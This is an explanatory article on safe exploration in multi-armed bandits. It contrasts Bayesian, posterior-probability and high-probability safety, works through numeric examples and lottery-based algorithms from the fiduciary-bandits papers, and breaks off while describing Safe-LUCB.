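# Bayesian safety and high-probability safety: what each guarantees when the truth is unknown

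## What do the two kinds of safety guarantee say?

Bayesian safety and high-probability safety are two conditions that a designer can place on a system that makes choices for people while still learning which choices are good. Bayesian safety requires each choice to be acceptable on average, given what the system believes at that moment. High-probability safety requires every choice to be acceptable given the actual facts. Because nobody knows those facts, the designer can promise this only up to a small stated chance of failure. The need to choose while learning arises in recommender systems, dose-finding, power-grid control, and generally wherever the only way to learn about an option is to try it on somebody.

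The usual model is the multi-armed bandit. In each round, the system picks one option, called an arm, sees a reward, and uses what it learned in later picks. In the version relevant here, each round also brings a new person, the agent, who bears the result of that one choice and does not come back. Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019), in *Fiduciary Bandits*, give the example of a navigation app. The app cannot tell how congested a road is unless somebody has driven it recently, so it occasionally sends a driver to find out. That driver may have a bad trip while later drivers benefit from the information, and an average over all drivers hides this. Bahar and colleagues therefore ask for guarantees for each agent separately.

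The standard for safety here is the default arm, which is the option an agent would take if the system did not exist. A safe system should leave nobody worse off than that option would.

Whether an arm meets the standard depends on facts the system doesn't know, represented by the parameter θ. For a new treatment, θ might be its true success rate. The value of θ stays fixed while the system learns. The expected reward of arm a is m(a, θ), and that of the default is m(0, θ). A Bayesian system starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, supplied by the designer. After each result, the system updates this distribution by Bayes' rule, and the updated distribution is called the posterior.

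### Three conditions

Bayesian safety compares two averages:

(A)  E[ m(a, θ) | Iₜ ] ≥ E[ m(0, θ) | Iₜ ]

Iₜ is the information available at the start of round t, meaning the prior and all the results so far. Those results are fixed because they have already been observed, while θ is treated as random because it is unknown. Both averages are over the posterior. If the system chooses the arm at random, the left side also averages over that choice. Anyone with the prior, the model and the log of past results can reproduce the calculation.

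The second condition, posterior-probability safety, uses the same ingredients differently:

(B)  Pr( m(a, θ) ≥ m(0, θ) | Iₜ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here the system adds up the posterior probability of all values of θ at which the arm is at least as good as the default, and requires the total to reach 1 − δ, say 95%. *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (Gelbart, Snoek and Adams, 2014) introduces a condition of this form with the example of a food company that wants a lower-calorie cookie that at least 95% of customers still like. The company can only estimate this share from taste tests, so it also sets how confident it must be that the true share is at least 95%. The final recipe must meet this requirement, but the recipes tried along the way need not. That is acceptable for cookies, but much less so when each trial involves a patient.

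Conditions A and B can disagree in either direction. Suppose the posterior gives an arm a 97% chance of beating the default by 1 unit and a 3% chance of falling short by 100. The arm passes B at δ = 0.05 because B limits only the probability of a shortfall, not its size. It fails A because the average difference is about −2. An arm can also pass A and fail B, since under A a large gain in one case can offset a loss in another.

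High-probability safety reverses the roles of θ and the data:

(C)  for every θ:  Pr( m(aₜ, θ) ≥ m(0, θ) for all rounds t = 1, …, T ) ≥ 1 − δ

Now θ is fixed and the data are random. The system picks its arms based on noisy results, so its choices are random too. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) gives this as the reason why guarantees on a learned policy have to be probabilistic. The formula means that if the same world were run many times with fresh noise each time, the system would make one or more unsafe choices in at most a share δ of the runs. The guarantee uses no prior, and "for every θ" means that it must hold in every world the designer's model allows, including the unlucky ones.

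Unlike A and B, C is a property of the whole procedure, so someone has to prove it before the system runs. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) make this explicit in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, where their version for a single decision is Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ. Here D is the random data, a is the learning algorithm and g measures undesirable behaviour in whatever the algorithm returns. The constraint determines which algorithms are acceptable, so the designer has to meet it at design time. Once the algorithm has returned a solution, that solution is either safe or not, and the user cannot tell which from the guarantee.

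The same form of guarantee is used for language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) presents an algorithm that splits the training data in two. It trains a candidate model on one part and uses the other to compute an upper bound on the expected harmfulness of the model's responses, which holds with probability 1 − δ. If the bound is too high, which can happen just because there is too little data, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

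### Why one promise can be certain and the other cannot

A system that enforces Bayesian safety always satisfies it, almost by construction. The condition concerns the system's own posterior, and the system can compute the posterior average before it acts. If no new arm passes, the system can choose the default, which passes because it is compared with itself. The true value of θ plays no part in the check, so even if θ is terrible, the choice was Bayesian-safe when the system made it.

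Nothing comparable is available when the system must learn an arm's true value from noisy observations. An arm that succeeds 40% of the time will give exactly 12 successes in 20 trials about 3.5% of the time, and an arm that succeeds 60% of the time will do so about 18% of the time. Twelve successes therefore favour the 60% rate without ruling out 40%, and more data can strengthen the evidence but never make it certain. Gelbart and colleagues make the same point about the cookie, noting that some uncertainty remains after any number of taste tests. Hernández-Lobato, Gelbart and colleagues (2015), in *A General Framework for Constrained Bayesian Optimization using Information-based Search*, repeat it for any constraint observed only through noisy evaluations. They propose using the posterior threshold instead, with δ set to a value like 0.05, but note that early on there may be no option that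 meets it.

A system could satisfy C with certainty by never leaving the default, but it would then learn nothing about the alternatives. If it leaves the default based on noisy data, it might violate C because the data may be misleading.

### The 2020 contrast

*Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) compares the two ideas. Its system is given the prior distribution of each arm's reward and has a safe arm whose reward is always 0. Condition A requires that in every round, the expected reward of the system's choice, given all the information available to it, is at least 0.

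They contrast this with *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019), whose motivating case is a power grid with operating limits that must hold in every round. There the limit depends on an unknown parameter, so the learner does not know at the start which actions are safe. It builds a confidence set, a region that contains the true parameter in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ, and takes only actions that are safe for every value in the region, which is condition C. The 2020 paper makes the same contrast with methods that learn a safe set using Gaussian processes, which are flexible statistical models of an unknown function. Bahar and colleagues observe that one never knows the safe decisions for certain in such settings, but does in theirs, because safety there depends on the system's knowledge, which is "perfect in the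 Bayesian sense".

The phrase is correct but easy to read too much into. The system has perfect knowledge of its prior and its data, and therefore of its posterior, but the posterior may not put much weight near the truth.

Bahar and colleagues also claim that their condition is stronger than the one in Amani and colleagues, because theirs always holds and the other holds only with high probability. This is hard to accept, because their condition concerns posterior averages while the other concerns true values, and neither implies the other (the numbers below show both failures). The guarantees also differ partly because the models differ. In the 2020 paper by Bahar and colleagues, each arm has one fixed reward, which a single pull reveals exactly. Amani and colleagues give their learner noisy losses and never let it observe how close an action came to the limit. Bahar and colleagues correctly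 say that their definition extends readily to noisy rewards, but the true value of an arm would then stay uncertain in their model too.

*Efficient Individually Rational Recommender System under Stochastic Order* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, keeps the condition but calls it ex-ante individual rationality, a term *Fiduciary Bandits* had already used. The term comes from economics, where a scheme is individually rational if nobody loses by taking part, and "ex ante" means before the outcome is known. The 2025 version also makes a milder comparison with Amani and colleagues' paper: both papers constrain each round, and in Amani and colleagues' the set of safe decisions remains uncertain.

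### Twelve successes in twenty trials

A small example shows how much the conditions can differ on the same data. The default is known to succeed exactly half the time. A new option has an unknown success rate θ with a uniform prior, so every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. The new option succeeds in 12 of 20 trials. The system must decide whether it may offer this option to the next agent.

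With a uniform prior, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 13 and 9, which are the numbers of successes and failures, each plus one. Its mean is 13/22, or about 0.59. That is above 0.5, so the option passes condition A. It would also have passed before the first trial, when the mean was exactly 0.5.

The same posterior gives a probability of about 19% that θ is below 0.5, and therefore about 81% that the new option is at least as good as the default. At δ = 0.05, condition B requires this probability to be at least 95%, so the option fails.

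For condition C the designer needs a rule that works whatever θ is. One classical tool, which Thomas and colleagues use in their algorithms, is Hoeffding's inequality. It limits how far the average of n independent results, each between 0 and 1, is likely to stray from the true mean. It gives the lower bound

observed rate − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

and whatever the true rate is, this bound exceeds it with probability at most δ. The rule is then to offer the new option only if the bound reaches 0.5. With n = 20 and δ = 0.05 the margin is √(3.00/40), about 0.27, so the bound is 0.60 − 0.27 = 0.33 and the option fails. Hoeffding's inequality is a blunt tool, since it makes no use of the exact distribution of the results, but a sharper one would not rescue the option here. An arm that is no better than a coin flip gets 12 or more successes in 20 trials about a quarter of the time.

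| Condition | Result with 12 of 20 | Required | Verdict | Successes needed in 20 trials | Trials needed if 60% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Bayesian safety | posterior mean 0.59 | 0.50 | pass | 10 | none |
| B, posterior-probability safety | posterior probability 0.81 | 0.95 | fail | 14 | about 70 |
| C, by Hoeffding's bound | lower bound 0.33 | 0.50 | fail | 16 | about 150 |

If the option keeps succeeding 60% of the time, as assumed in the last column, Hoeffding's margin has to shrink to 0.1, which takes 150 trials. Because the margin is proportional to 1/√n, an option with half the advantage, succeeding 55% of the time, would need about 600 trials.

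A different prior can reverse the disagreement. Suppose the designer's prior is equivalent to having seen 10 successes in 100 earlier trials. After 90 successes in 150 real trials, the new option passes the Hoeffding test but fails condition A, because its posterior mean is (10 + 90)/(100 + 150) = 0.40. Two designers with the same data will get the same result from the Hoeffding test if they use the same δ, but they can disagree about A and B if they started from different priors.

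The figure of 150 relies on a bound that is valid only for a single sample size fixed in advance. A bandit system looks at its data after every agent. If it recomputes the bound each time and switches as soon as the bound reaches 0.5, each check is another opportunity for a false pass, and the overall failure probability can exceed 5%. Condition C requires safety in all rounds at once, so it needs bounds that hold in all rounds at once, and these are generally wider. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) uses a confidence set of this kind, which stays valid even when the system's earlier data determine which arms it considers next. Given the prior and the model, the posterior needs no such correction, because it depends on the results and not on when the system planned to stop.

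### Totals over a run, and single outcomes

Conditions A, B and C all concern the expected reward of a choice made for one agent. Two other kinds of constraint in the same literature are also called safety, but they protect different things.

The first kind of guarantee applies to a running total. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) requires that at every point in the run the system has earned at least a share 1 − α of what the default would have earned by then. With α = 0.1, a company that experiments on its website never loses more than 10% of its revenue compared with the old site. This is a sensible guarantee for the company to want, but it gives very little protection to the person served in a given round. Suppose the default always earns 1 per round and the system plays it for 100 rounds. The system has then earned 100, when the constraint required only 90. The next 11 people can all get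 nothing, because after 111 rounds the constraint requires 99.9 and the system still has 100.

Constraints in this family also differ in whether they apply to actual or expected rewards. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) constrains the total reward the system actually collects, including the effects of luck. Cheng constrains the total expected reward, and says that this does not cover every noisy path the rewards might take. Papers also use the term "stage-wise" differently. Both the 2020 paper and Amani and colleagues apply it to cumulative constraints, because the system has to meet them at every stage, while recent papers tend to reserve it for constraints on each individual round. For instance, *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the expected reward in each round to reach a fixed fraction of the baseline's,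 and *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) aims for safety in every round and for every type of case at once, with high probability. These per-round constraints are closely related to condition C.

The other kind of constraint applies to the actual outcome for one agent. If the new option in the example truly succeeds 60% of the time, it meets the standard but still fails for four agents in ten, which all three conditions allow. In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) argue that an expected-value limit is too weak when the choice of action also affects how much outcomes vary, as when a higher dose of a drug makes the response stronger but less predictable. They require the realised cost in each round, such as the toxicity a patient suffers, to stay below a threshold with probability at least 1 − δ.

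This brings in a second source of chance. In the paper's notation, δ is the tolerated chance that a patient reacts badly even when the drug's average toxicity is known, and δ′ is the chance that the system's estimate of that average is wrong. More data can improve the estimate but don't reduce how much patients vary around the average. Only a lower dose protects against that variation.

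## How can a system explore and stay safe by its own beliefs?

Checking whether one choice is Bayesian-safe takes a single calculation. Choosing among safe options is harder, because some let the system learn about new arms while others leave it with nothing more it is allowed to try. Bahar and colleagues studied this planning problem in *Fiduciary Bandits* and again in *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety*, which they revised in 2025 as *Efficient Individually Rational Recommender System under Stochastic Order*.

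The solution relies on lotteries, or portfolios. The system may offer an arm that it expects to be worse than the default if the lottery also includes an arm that it expects to be better, and the lottery's expected reward is no lower than the default's.

### The model

All three papers share the simplification already mentioned: each arm has one fixed reward, and a single trial reveals it. In the notation of the previous section, θ is the list of these rewards. The system knows the prior for every arm, and the rewards are independent, so one arm's reward gives no information about another's. Agents take whatever arm the system draws. (*Fiduciary Bandits* and the 2025 paper also treat agents who can refuse, which requires a further condition called incentive compatibility.)

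In this setting, an arm's expected reward is its prior mean, μ, until an agent tries it. After that, its expected reward is the reward that agent received. Without a safety constraint, the system would need little planning, because it could give each arm to one agent and then give the best arm to everyone else.

In *Fiduciary Bandits*, the rewards are whole numbers from 0 to H, and the default is the arm with the highest prior mean, which an agent who knew only the priors would choose. No one knows the default's reward until an agent takes it, so a Bayesian-safe system has to give it to the first agent. In the two later papers, the default has a known reward of 0. Below, an untried arm is "promising" if its prior mean is above the default's expected reward and "unpromising" if it is below.

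### Four standards, from strict to loose

Bahar and colleagues place Bayesian safety on a scale between a system that always does what looks best for the current agent and a system with no constraint. One of their examples has three arms. Arm 1 is equally likely to be worth any whole number from 0 to 30, arm 2 from 0 to 20, and arm 3 from 0 to 10. The means are 15, 10 and 5, so arm 1 is the default.

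The strictest standard, **delegate**, requires the system to act as the agent would with all of the system's information. This is a greedy rule, which means the system must always choose the arm with the highest expected reward. Suppose the default turns out to be worth 4 and the next agent gets arm 2, which turns out to be worth 7. Arm 3 has a mean of only 5, so every later agent gets arm 2. Nobody ever learns whether arm 3 is better, even though it has a 3 in 11 chance of being worth 8 or more.

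**Ex-post individual rationality** requires every arm the system might draw to have an expected reward at least as high as the default's. If the default is 4, arm 3 passes because its mean is 5, so the system may try it even after seeing 7 from arm 2. If the default is 8, arm 2 still passes but arm 3 does not.

"Ex post" here means after the system has drawn an arm from its lottery, although the term often means after all uncertainty is gone. The agent hasn't received the reward yet, and that reward may be lower than the default's. When the default is worth 4, arm 3 passes this test even though it is worth less than 4 in 4 cases out of 11.

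**Ex-ante individual rationality** is Bayesian safety. It requires only that the lottery's expected reward at least match the default's. With the default at 8, a lottery with 60% on arm 2 and 40% on arm 3 passes because its expected reward is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, although arm 3 would fail by itself.

**Full exploration.** The system tries every arm once, whatever it expects, and then settles on the best.

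Bayesian safety can still rule out all exploration. If the default turns out to be worth 12, any lottery that includes arm 2 or arm 3 averages less than 12, so the system has to stay with the default forever, even though arm 2 has a 38% chance of being worth more than 12.

Bahar and colleagues accept that relaxing the delegate standard may be impossible in some fields, and mention banking and health care. The drawback of keeping the standard is that a greedy system often learns very little. This is also true when rewards are noisy, but for a different reason. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, study agents who see the full record of past successes and failures for two arms and pick whichever looks better. If a good arm has an unlucky start, it can happen that nobody picks it again. They prove that the probability of almost all the agents ending up on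 the worse arm is at least of the order of the gap between the two arms' success rates. The total loss then grows in proportion to the number of agents, while the best bandit algorithms keep it to the order of the logarithm of that number. Agents who start from independent beta priors and follow their posteriors fail in the same way. Greedy choice does work in some special cases that a designer can't count on, for example when agents' preferences differ enough that together they try everything.

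### How to weight a portfolio

Let d be the default's expected reward. Take a promising arm i, with μᵢ > d, and an unpromising arm j, with μⱼ < d. If the lottery draws arm j with probability w, its expected reward is (1 − w)μᵢ + wμⱼ. Bayesian safety requires this to be at least d. The system wants to try arm j, so it raises w until the two are equal:

(1 − w)μᵢ + wμⱼ = d

w = (μᵢ − d) / (μᵢ − μⱼ)

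The numerator is the advantage of the promising arm over the default, and the denominator is the gap between the promising and unpromising arms. A larger advantage allows a higher chance of trying the unpromising arm, and a lower μⱼ reduces it.

The system puts as much weight as it can on the unpromising arm because the promising arm's prior mean can offset it only until somebody draws the promising arm. After that, the promising arm's value is known and might be below the default.

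The system can also use lotteries over three or more arms, but it never needs to. Bahar and colleagues prove that every safe lottery over untried arms is a mixture of safe lotteries over one or two arms. A mixture's value is the weighted average of its parts' values, so at least one part must be as good as the mixture. The system therefore has to consider only about K² lotteries, where K is the number of arms, instead of infinitely many.

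### An example with four arms

The two later papers both use an example with a default worth 0 and four other arms. The priors for those four arms are normal with standard deviation 1 and means 2, 1, −1 and −2.

Giving arm 1 to the first agent and arm 2 to the second is the obvious way to start, and both choices are safe, but it can end exploration early. If both arms turn out to be negative, only arms 3 and 4 are left to try. Both have negative means under the system's beliefs, and nothing with a positive value remains to balance them. Every later agent then gets the default, however good arms 3 and 4 really are.

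Bahar and colleagues start instead with a lottery that picks arm 1 with probability 1/3 and arm 3 with probability 2/3. It is safe because its expected reward is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × (−1) = 0. With probability 2/3, the system learns arm 3's reward and can still use both promising arms in later lotteries. The lottery lowers the first agent's expected reward to 0, from the 2 that arm 1 alone would have offered.

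With these priors, the better order gains very little. Arms 1 and 2 are both negative in about 0.4% of cases, and being stranded only matters if arm 3 or arm 4 is positive, so the bad order does harm in about 1 run in 1,600. In the paper's example, arms 1 and 2 are negative and arms 3 and 4 are both positive. The paper calls the probability of this case non-negligible, but it is about 1 in 77,000. The benefit becomes substantial when the system is less certain at the start. If the standard deviations were 3 instead of 1, the bad order would do harm in about 5% of runs.

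### Why the order doesn't change the chance of trying everything

The system has four two-arm lotteries to choose from. The formula for w gives the chance that each of them draws its unpromising arm:

| | With arm 3 (mean −1) | With arm 4 (mean −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 (mean 2) | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Arm 2 (mean 1) | 1/2 | 1/3 |

To calculate how likely the system is to try all four arms before it runs out of promising ones, we assume that it keeps playing two-arm lotteries over untried arms. This ignores the fact that a positive reward would make further exploration easy.

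Say it uses arm 1 before arm 2, and arm 3 before arm 4. The first lottery draws arm 3 with probability 2/3. After that, arm 4 has two chances. The lottery with arm 1 draws it half the time, and if that lottery draws arm 1 instead, the lottery with arm 2 draws it a third of the time. Together this gives 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. If the first lottery draws arm 1 instead, which happens with probability 1/3, then arm 2 must last through two lotteries in a row, and the chance of success is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Overall:

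2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/2

Now reverse both orders, so that the system uses arm 2 before arm 1 and arm 4 before arm 3. The first lottery draws arm 4 with probability 1/3, and arm 3 then has a chance of 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6. If the first lottery draws arm 2 instead, arm 1 has to last through both remaining lotteries, with a chance of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Overall:

1/3 × 5/6 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/2

The answer is the same. Bahar and colleagues prove that, for any given set of prior means, every sequence of these two-arm lotteries has the same chance of trying all the arms. They call the result "rather surprising", and most of their later argument depends on it.

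The order does affect which arms remain untried when the system fails to try them all. If arm 3, the less bad of the two unpromising arms, goes first, both remain untried with probability 1/6, and only arm 4 does with probability 1/3. If arm 4 goes first, both remain untried with probability 1/3, and only arm 3 does with probability 1/6. Putting arm 3 first therefore halves the chance that the system learns about neither.

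### The algorithm

The number of untried arms matters less once the system has found one positive reward. Suppose the best reward so far is a known value x > 0. The system can offer that arm to any number of agents. It can therefore run a lottery between that arm and any untried arm with negative mean μⱼ, giving the untried arm probability x / (x + |μⱼ|), and repeat the lottery with each new agent until the untried arm comes up. If x is 1.5 and the untried arm is arm 4, the probability is 3/7, and it takes 7/3 agents on average. With enough agents, the system can explore every arm this way.

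Bahar and colleagues use this to reduce the task to a type of Markov decision process. The state is the set of untried arms. In each state, the system picks a safe lottery over those arms, tries the arm it draws, and removes that arm from the set. The process ends when no safe lottery remains, either because the promising arms have run out or because the system has tried everything. If any observed reward was positive, the final payoff is the highest reward among all the arms, including the untried ones, since repeated lotteries will eventually reveal those too. Otherwise, the payoff is 0, because every later agent gets the default.

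The best policy for this problem is a simple index rule. The system takes any promising arm and mixes it with the unpromising arm that has the highest prior mean. It doesn't matter which promising arm it takes. When no unpromising arms are left, it plays the promising ones by themselves. The complete algorithm in the 2025 paper has three steps:

1. Play lotteries according to the index rule until no safe lottery over untried arms remains.
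2. If any reward so far is positive, mix the best arm found with each untried arm in turn, repeating each lottery until the untried arm comes up.
3. Give the best arm to everybody else, or the default if no reward was positive.

The 2020 version leaves step 1 as soon as it gets a positive reward and then tries the remaining promising arms by themselves. Both versions reach the same average reward in the long run.

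*Fiduciary Bandits* has an earlier algorithm of the same kind for a default whose reward is unknown at the start. Bahar and colleagues trace it on four arms with prior means of 20, 15, 10 and 5, whose true rewards are 6, 3, 7 and 2. One possible run goes like this:

| Agent | What the system offers | Expected reward | Arm drawn | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | arm 1, the default | 20 | 1 | 6 |
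| 2 | 10% arm 2, 90% arm 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 20% arm 3, 80% arm 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 4, and more if needed | 50% arm 3, 50% arm 4 | 6 | 3, until arm 4 comes up | 7, then 2 |
| all later agents | arm 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |

Once the first agent has revealed that the default is worth 6, every exploratory lottery has an expected reward of exactly 6. But agent 2 gets 3, and the agent who draws arm 4 gets 2. Every agent after that gets 7.

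Arm 2 has a mean of 15 and is clearly the better bet for agent 2, so a delegate would choose it for certain. The Bayesian-safe algorithm gives agent 2 only a 10% chance of getting it. The algorithm uses arm 2's high mean to offset the risk of trying arm 4, because what it learns from arm 4 will be useful to every later agent.

### When the index rule is optimal

A system could solve the planning problem without an index rule by working backwards from the final states and comparing every two-arm lottery in every state. With K arms there are 2ᴷ possible sets of untried arms, so the work grows like 2ᴷK², or about a trillion steps for 30 arms. (The earlier algorithm also tracks rewards up to H, so its work grows like 2ᴷK²H².) The index rule only requires sorting the arms by their prior means, which takes on the order of K log K steps, or about 150 for 30 arms.

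Bahar and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal under one extra assumption, called stochastic order, which applies only to the unpromising arms. Of any two such arms, one must be at least as likely as the other to reach any given reward level. Normal distributions with the same spread satisfy this, and so do arms whose rewards take the same two possible values.

The assumption of stochastic order is needed so that three reasons for trying an unpromising arm all rank the arms the same way. An arm with a higher mean can be given more weight in the lottery, an arm with a higher chance of a positive reward is more likely to open up all the others, and a high reward is valuable in itself.

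A small change to the four-arm example shows what can go wrong otherwise. Let arm 3 be worth −1 for certain and arm 4 be worth 7 with probability 1/4 and −5 with probability 3/4, which keeps its mean at −2. The index rule tries arm 3 first, although arm 3's value is never positive. If arms 1 and 2 both turn out negative, the system tries arm 4 with probability 1/2 under the index rule, but would try it with probability 2/3 if arm 4 went first. The lotteries are the same as before because the means haven't changed.

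For such cases, the paper conjectures a different index, which multiplies an arm's chance of being positive by the expected best reward if it is, then divides by the size of its negative mean. Arm 3 would score zero and go last. The paper gives no general proof, although the smallest cases support the conjecture. Without stochastic order, a designer who needs a guaranteed optimum still has to do the exponential calculation.

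### How quickly the algorithm gets there

The algorithm's average reward approaches the best that any Bayesian-safe algorithm could achieve with unlimited agents. Bahar and colleagues show that once the number of agents, T, is large enough, the average is at least

(1 − K(1 + η · E[1/δ]) / T) × the best achievable average

Here η is the size of the most negative prior mean, and δ is the highest positive reward among the promising arms. The fraction comes from counting the lotteries each arm needs. Each repeated lottery draws its untried arm with probability at least δ/(δ + η), so each arm needs at most 1 + η/δ agents on average. If all rewards are whole numbers between −H and H, the shortfall is at most K(H + 1)/T of the best achievable average. With 10 arms and H = 10, this bound is 1% after 11,000 agents. The 2020 paper has a similar bound based on the actual rewards rather than an average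 over the prior.

The 2025 bound is much less useful when positive rewards can be arbitrarily small. If the best reward found so far is 0.001, a lottery can put only about 0.1% probability on an arm with a mean of −1. For continuous priors that extend across zero, such as truncated normal distributions, the average of 1/δ is infinite. The algorithm still converges, but the bound places no limit on how long that takes.

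The algorithm is also not optimal for a fixed number of agents, because it keeps exploring even when too few remain for a discovery to make up for the reward lost by exploring. The paper leaves the question of when to stop for future work. If every reward is one of the same two values, however, a high reward is the best possible, and a version that stops exploring once it finds one is optimal as long as T is above some minimum.

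### What the constraint costs

All of these results compare the algorithm with other Bayesian-safe algorithms. In *Fiduciary Bandits*, Bahar and colleagues also measure how much reward the safety standards themselves give up. They compare the best long-run average under each standard with the best under the next stricter one, and construct examples in which the ratio is large. K now includes the default. The ratios they state for these examples are at least:

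- full exploration to Bayesian safety: H(1 − e^(−K/H))
- Bayesian safety to ex-post individual rationality: ((H + 2)/3)(1 − e^(−(K−2)/H))
- ex-post individual rationality to the delegate standard: (H/3)(1 − e^(−(K−2)/H))

All three examples use long shots, which are arms that give a reward of H with probability just under 1/H and 0 otherwise, so their mean reward is just under 1. The table shows the actual averages for 10 arms and H = 10.

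| Standards compared | Arms other than the long shots | Average under looser standard | Average under stricter standard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exploration and Bayesian safety | default always pays 1 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| Bayesian safety and ex-post | default pays 10 one time in nine, otherwise 1; another arm always pays 2 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Ex-post and delegate | default pays 0 or 2 with equal chance; another arm always pays 1 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

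In the top row, each long shot has a slightly lower expected reward than the default, and no other arm can make up the difference. A Bayesian-safe system can therefore never try any of them, while full exploration has a good chance of finding a reward of 10. The middle row includes an arm that always gives 2. When the default gives 1, a Bayesian-safe system can mix this arm with each long shot in turn. An ex-post system can't, because it would have to draw a long shot whose own mean is below 1. In the bottom row, when the default gives 0, an ex-post system can try all the long shots, while a delegate takes the certain 1 and keeps taking it.

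The published formula for the middle comparison slightly overstates the ratio in this example when there are very many arms. With H = 10, the formula approaches 4, but the true ratio can't exceed about 3.5, because no system can average more than 10 and the ex-post system averages 2.9. The proof counts the full gain from the long shots even when the default already yields 10. The main result still holds, since the ratio grows in proportion to H.

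These are worst cases, and the top one depends on the long shots having a mean just under 1. If their mean were exactly 1, the system could try all of them and lose nothing in the long run. If every other arm falls short of the default, even slightly, exploration stops. An untried arm that the system expects to beat the default keeps exploration going for a while, but it may turn out worse than expected once tried. An arm already known to beat the default, by any amount, lets the system eventually try every arm.

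The safety constraint reduces reward much less when the arms resemble one another. Suppose every reward is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to H, except that the default's expected reward is very slightly higher than the others'. About half the time, the default's reward is above H/2, so the system must keep it and earns about 3H/4 on average. The other half of the time, every other arm satisfies the safety constraint, and with many arms the system finds one worth nearly H. The overall average is about 3H/8 + H/2 = 7H/8, while full exploration would get nearly H. Full exploration therefore earns at most about 8/7 times as much for any number of arms, so the safety constraint reduces the achievable reward by at most about an eighth.

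### Limits of the model

This approach relies mainly on the assumption that rewards are fixed. Because one trial reveals an arm's reward completely, only one agent has to receive a bad arm, and a good arm can support other lotteries with no risk that it was misjudged. The assumption is a poor fit for the navigation app that motivates *Fiduciary Bandits*, since a road congested at noon may be clear by one o'clock. The paper suggests that a system might be able to try unpromising arms more often if rewards changed over time, but it doesn't develop the idea.

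The system also needs the correct prior for every arm, because the prior means set the weights. If arm 3 in the four-arm example had a true mean of −2 instead of −1, the opening lottery would have a true expected reward of −2/3, even though it passes the system's own check. The system also relies on the arms being independent. If a bad result from arm 1 made arm 2 look worse, the system would have to recalculate all its lotteries after every trial, and an index based on the original means might no longer be optimal.

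Updating is exact in this model, mainly because the system replaces an arm's prior with a number once and never revises it. With noisy rewards, it would have to track a full posterior for each arm. A list of untried arms would no longer describe what it knows, and neither the index rule nor its proof would carry over unchanged.

Adapting the safety condition to other purposes is easier. Bahar and colleagues note that a designer could replace each reward X with some function f(X), for example one that counts losses double, and require the average of f(X) to be at least 0. Their planning results still hold as long as f preserves the stochastic order. For noisy rewards, *Fiduciary Bandits* suggests either assuming a prior and applying the same conditions to the posterior, or requiring the conditions to hold with high probability.

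## How can a system stay safe when the limit depends on an unknown parameter?

A Bayesian-safe system relies on its prior to justify trying a new action. High-probability safety has to hold whatever θ is, so a system with this guarantee needs other evidence that an untried action is safe. Most algorithms get that evidence from a confidence set, as Amani and colleagues do in their power-grid problem. These algorithms start with actions that the designer already knows to be safe. As data come in, the confidence set shrinks and more actions qualify as safe.

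This works only if the results of one action give information about other actions. When arms are independent, as in *Fiduciary Bandits*, no amount of data about the safe arms can show that a new one is safe. The methods below therefore assume that rewards and limits are linear in the action, or at least that similar actions have similar results.

### Safe-LUCB step by step

Amani and colleagues call their algorithm Safe-LUCB, after a standard method for linear bandits. In a linear bandit, an action x is a list of d numbers, such as the amounts of demand a grid operator shifts at d sites. The parameter θ is also a list of d numbers. The expected loss is θ·x, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The limit has a similar form:

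θ·Bx ≤ c

The system is given the matrix B and the positive number c. After each action it observes a noisy loss, but it never observes θ·Bx. It can still learn about the limit from the losses, because both depend on the same θ.

At the start, the system knows only that the length of θ is at most S. For a given action, θ·Bx is largest when θ has length S and points in the same direction as Bx, and it then equals S‖Bx‖, where ‖Bx‖ is the length of Bx. So every action with

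‖Bx‖ ≤ c/S

is safe for every possible θ. For the first T′ rounds, the system draws random actions from this set. If the bound S is correct, these rounds are safe with certainty.

The system then estimates θ by least squares, with a small penalty λ that keeps the estimate from becoming too large:

θ̂ₜ = Aₜ⁻¹ Σ ℓₛxₛ, where Aₜ = λI + Σ xₛxₛᵀ

The sums run over all earlier rounds s, and ℓₛ is the loss observed in round s. The matrix Aₜ records how much the system has learned in each direction. The confidence set is the ellipsoid of all v with

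(v − θ̂ₜ)ᵀ Aₜ (v − θ̂ₜ) ≤ βₜ²

which is narrow in directions the system has tried often and wide in the others. Its radius is

βₜ = R√( d ln( (1 + (t − 1)L²/λ) / δ ) ) + √λ S

where R bounds the noise and L is the greatest length an action can have.

The safe decision set contains every action x for which v·Bx ≤ c for all v in the ellipsoid. From this set, the system picks the action whose loss would be lowest under the most favourable v. It is therefore pessimistic about the limit and optimistic about the loss. This optimism makes it explore by trying actions that look good only because little is known about them, and the results correct the estimate.

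### One event for the whole run

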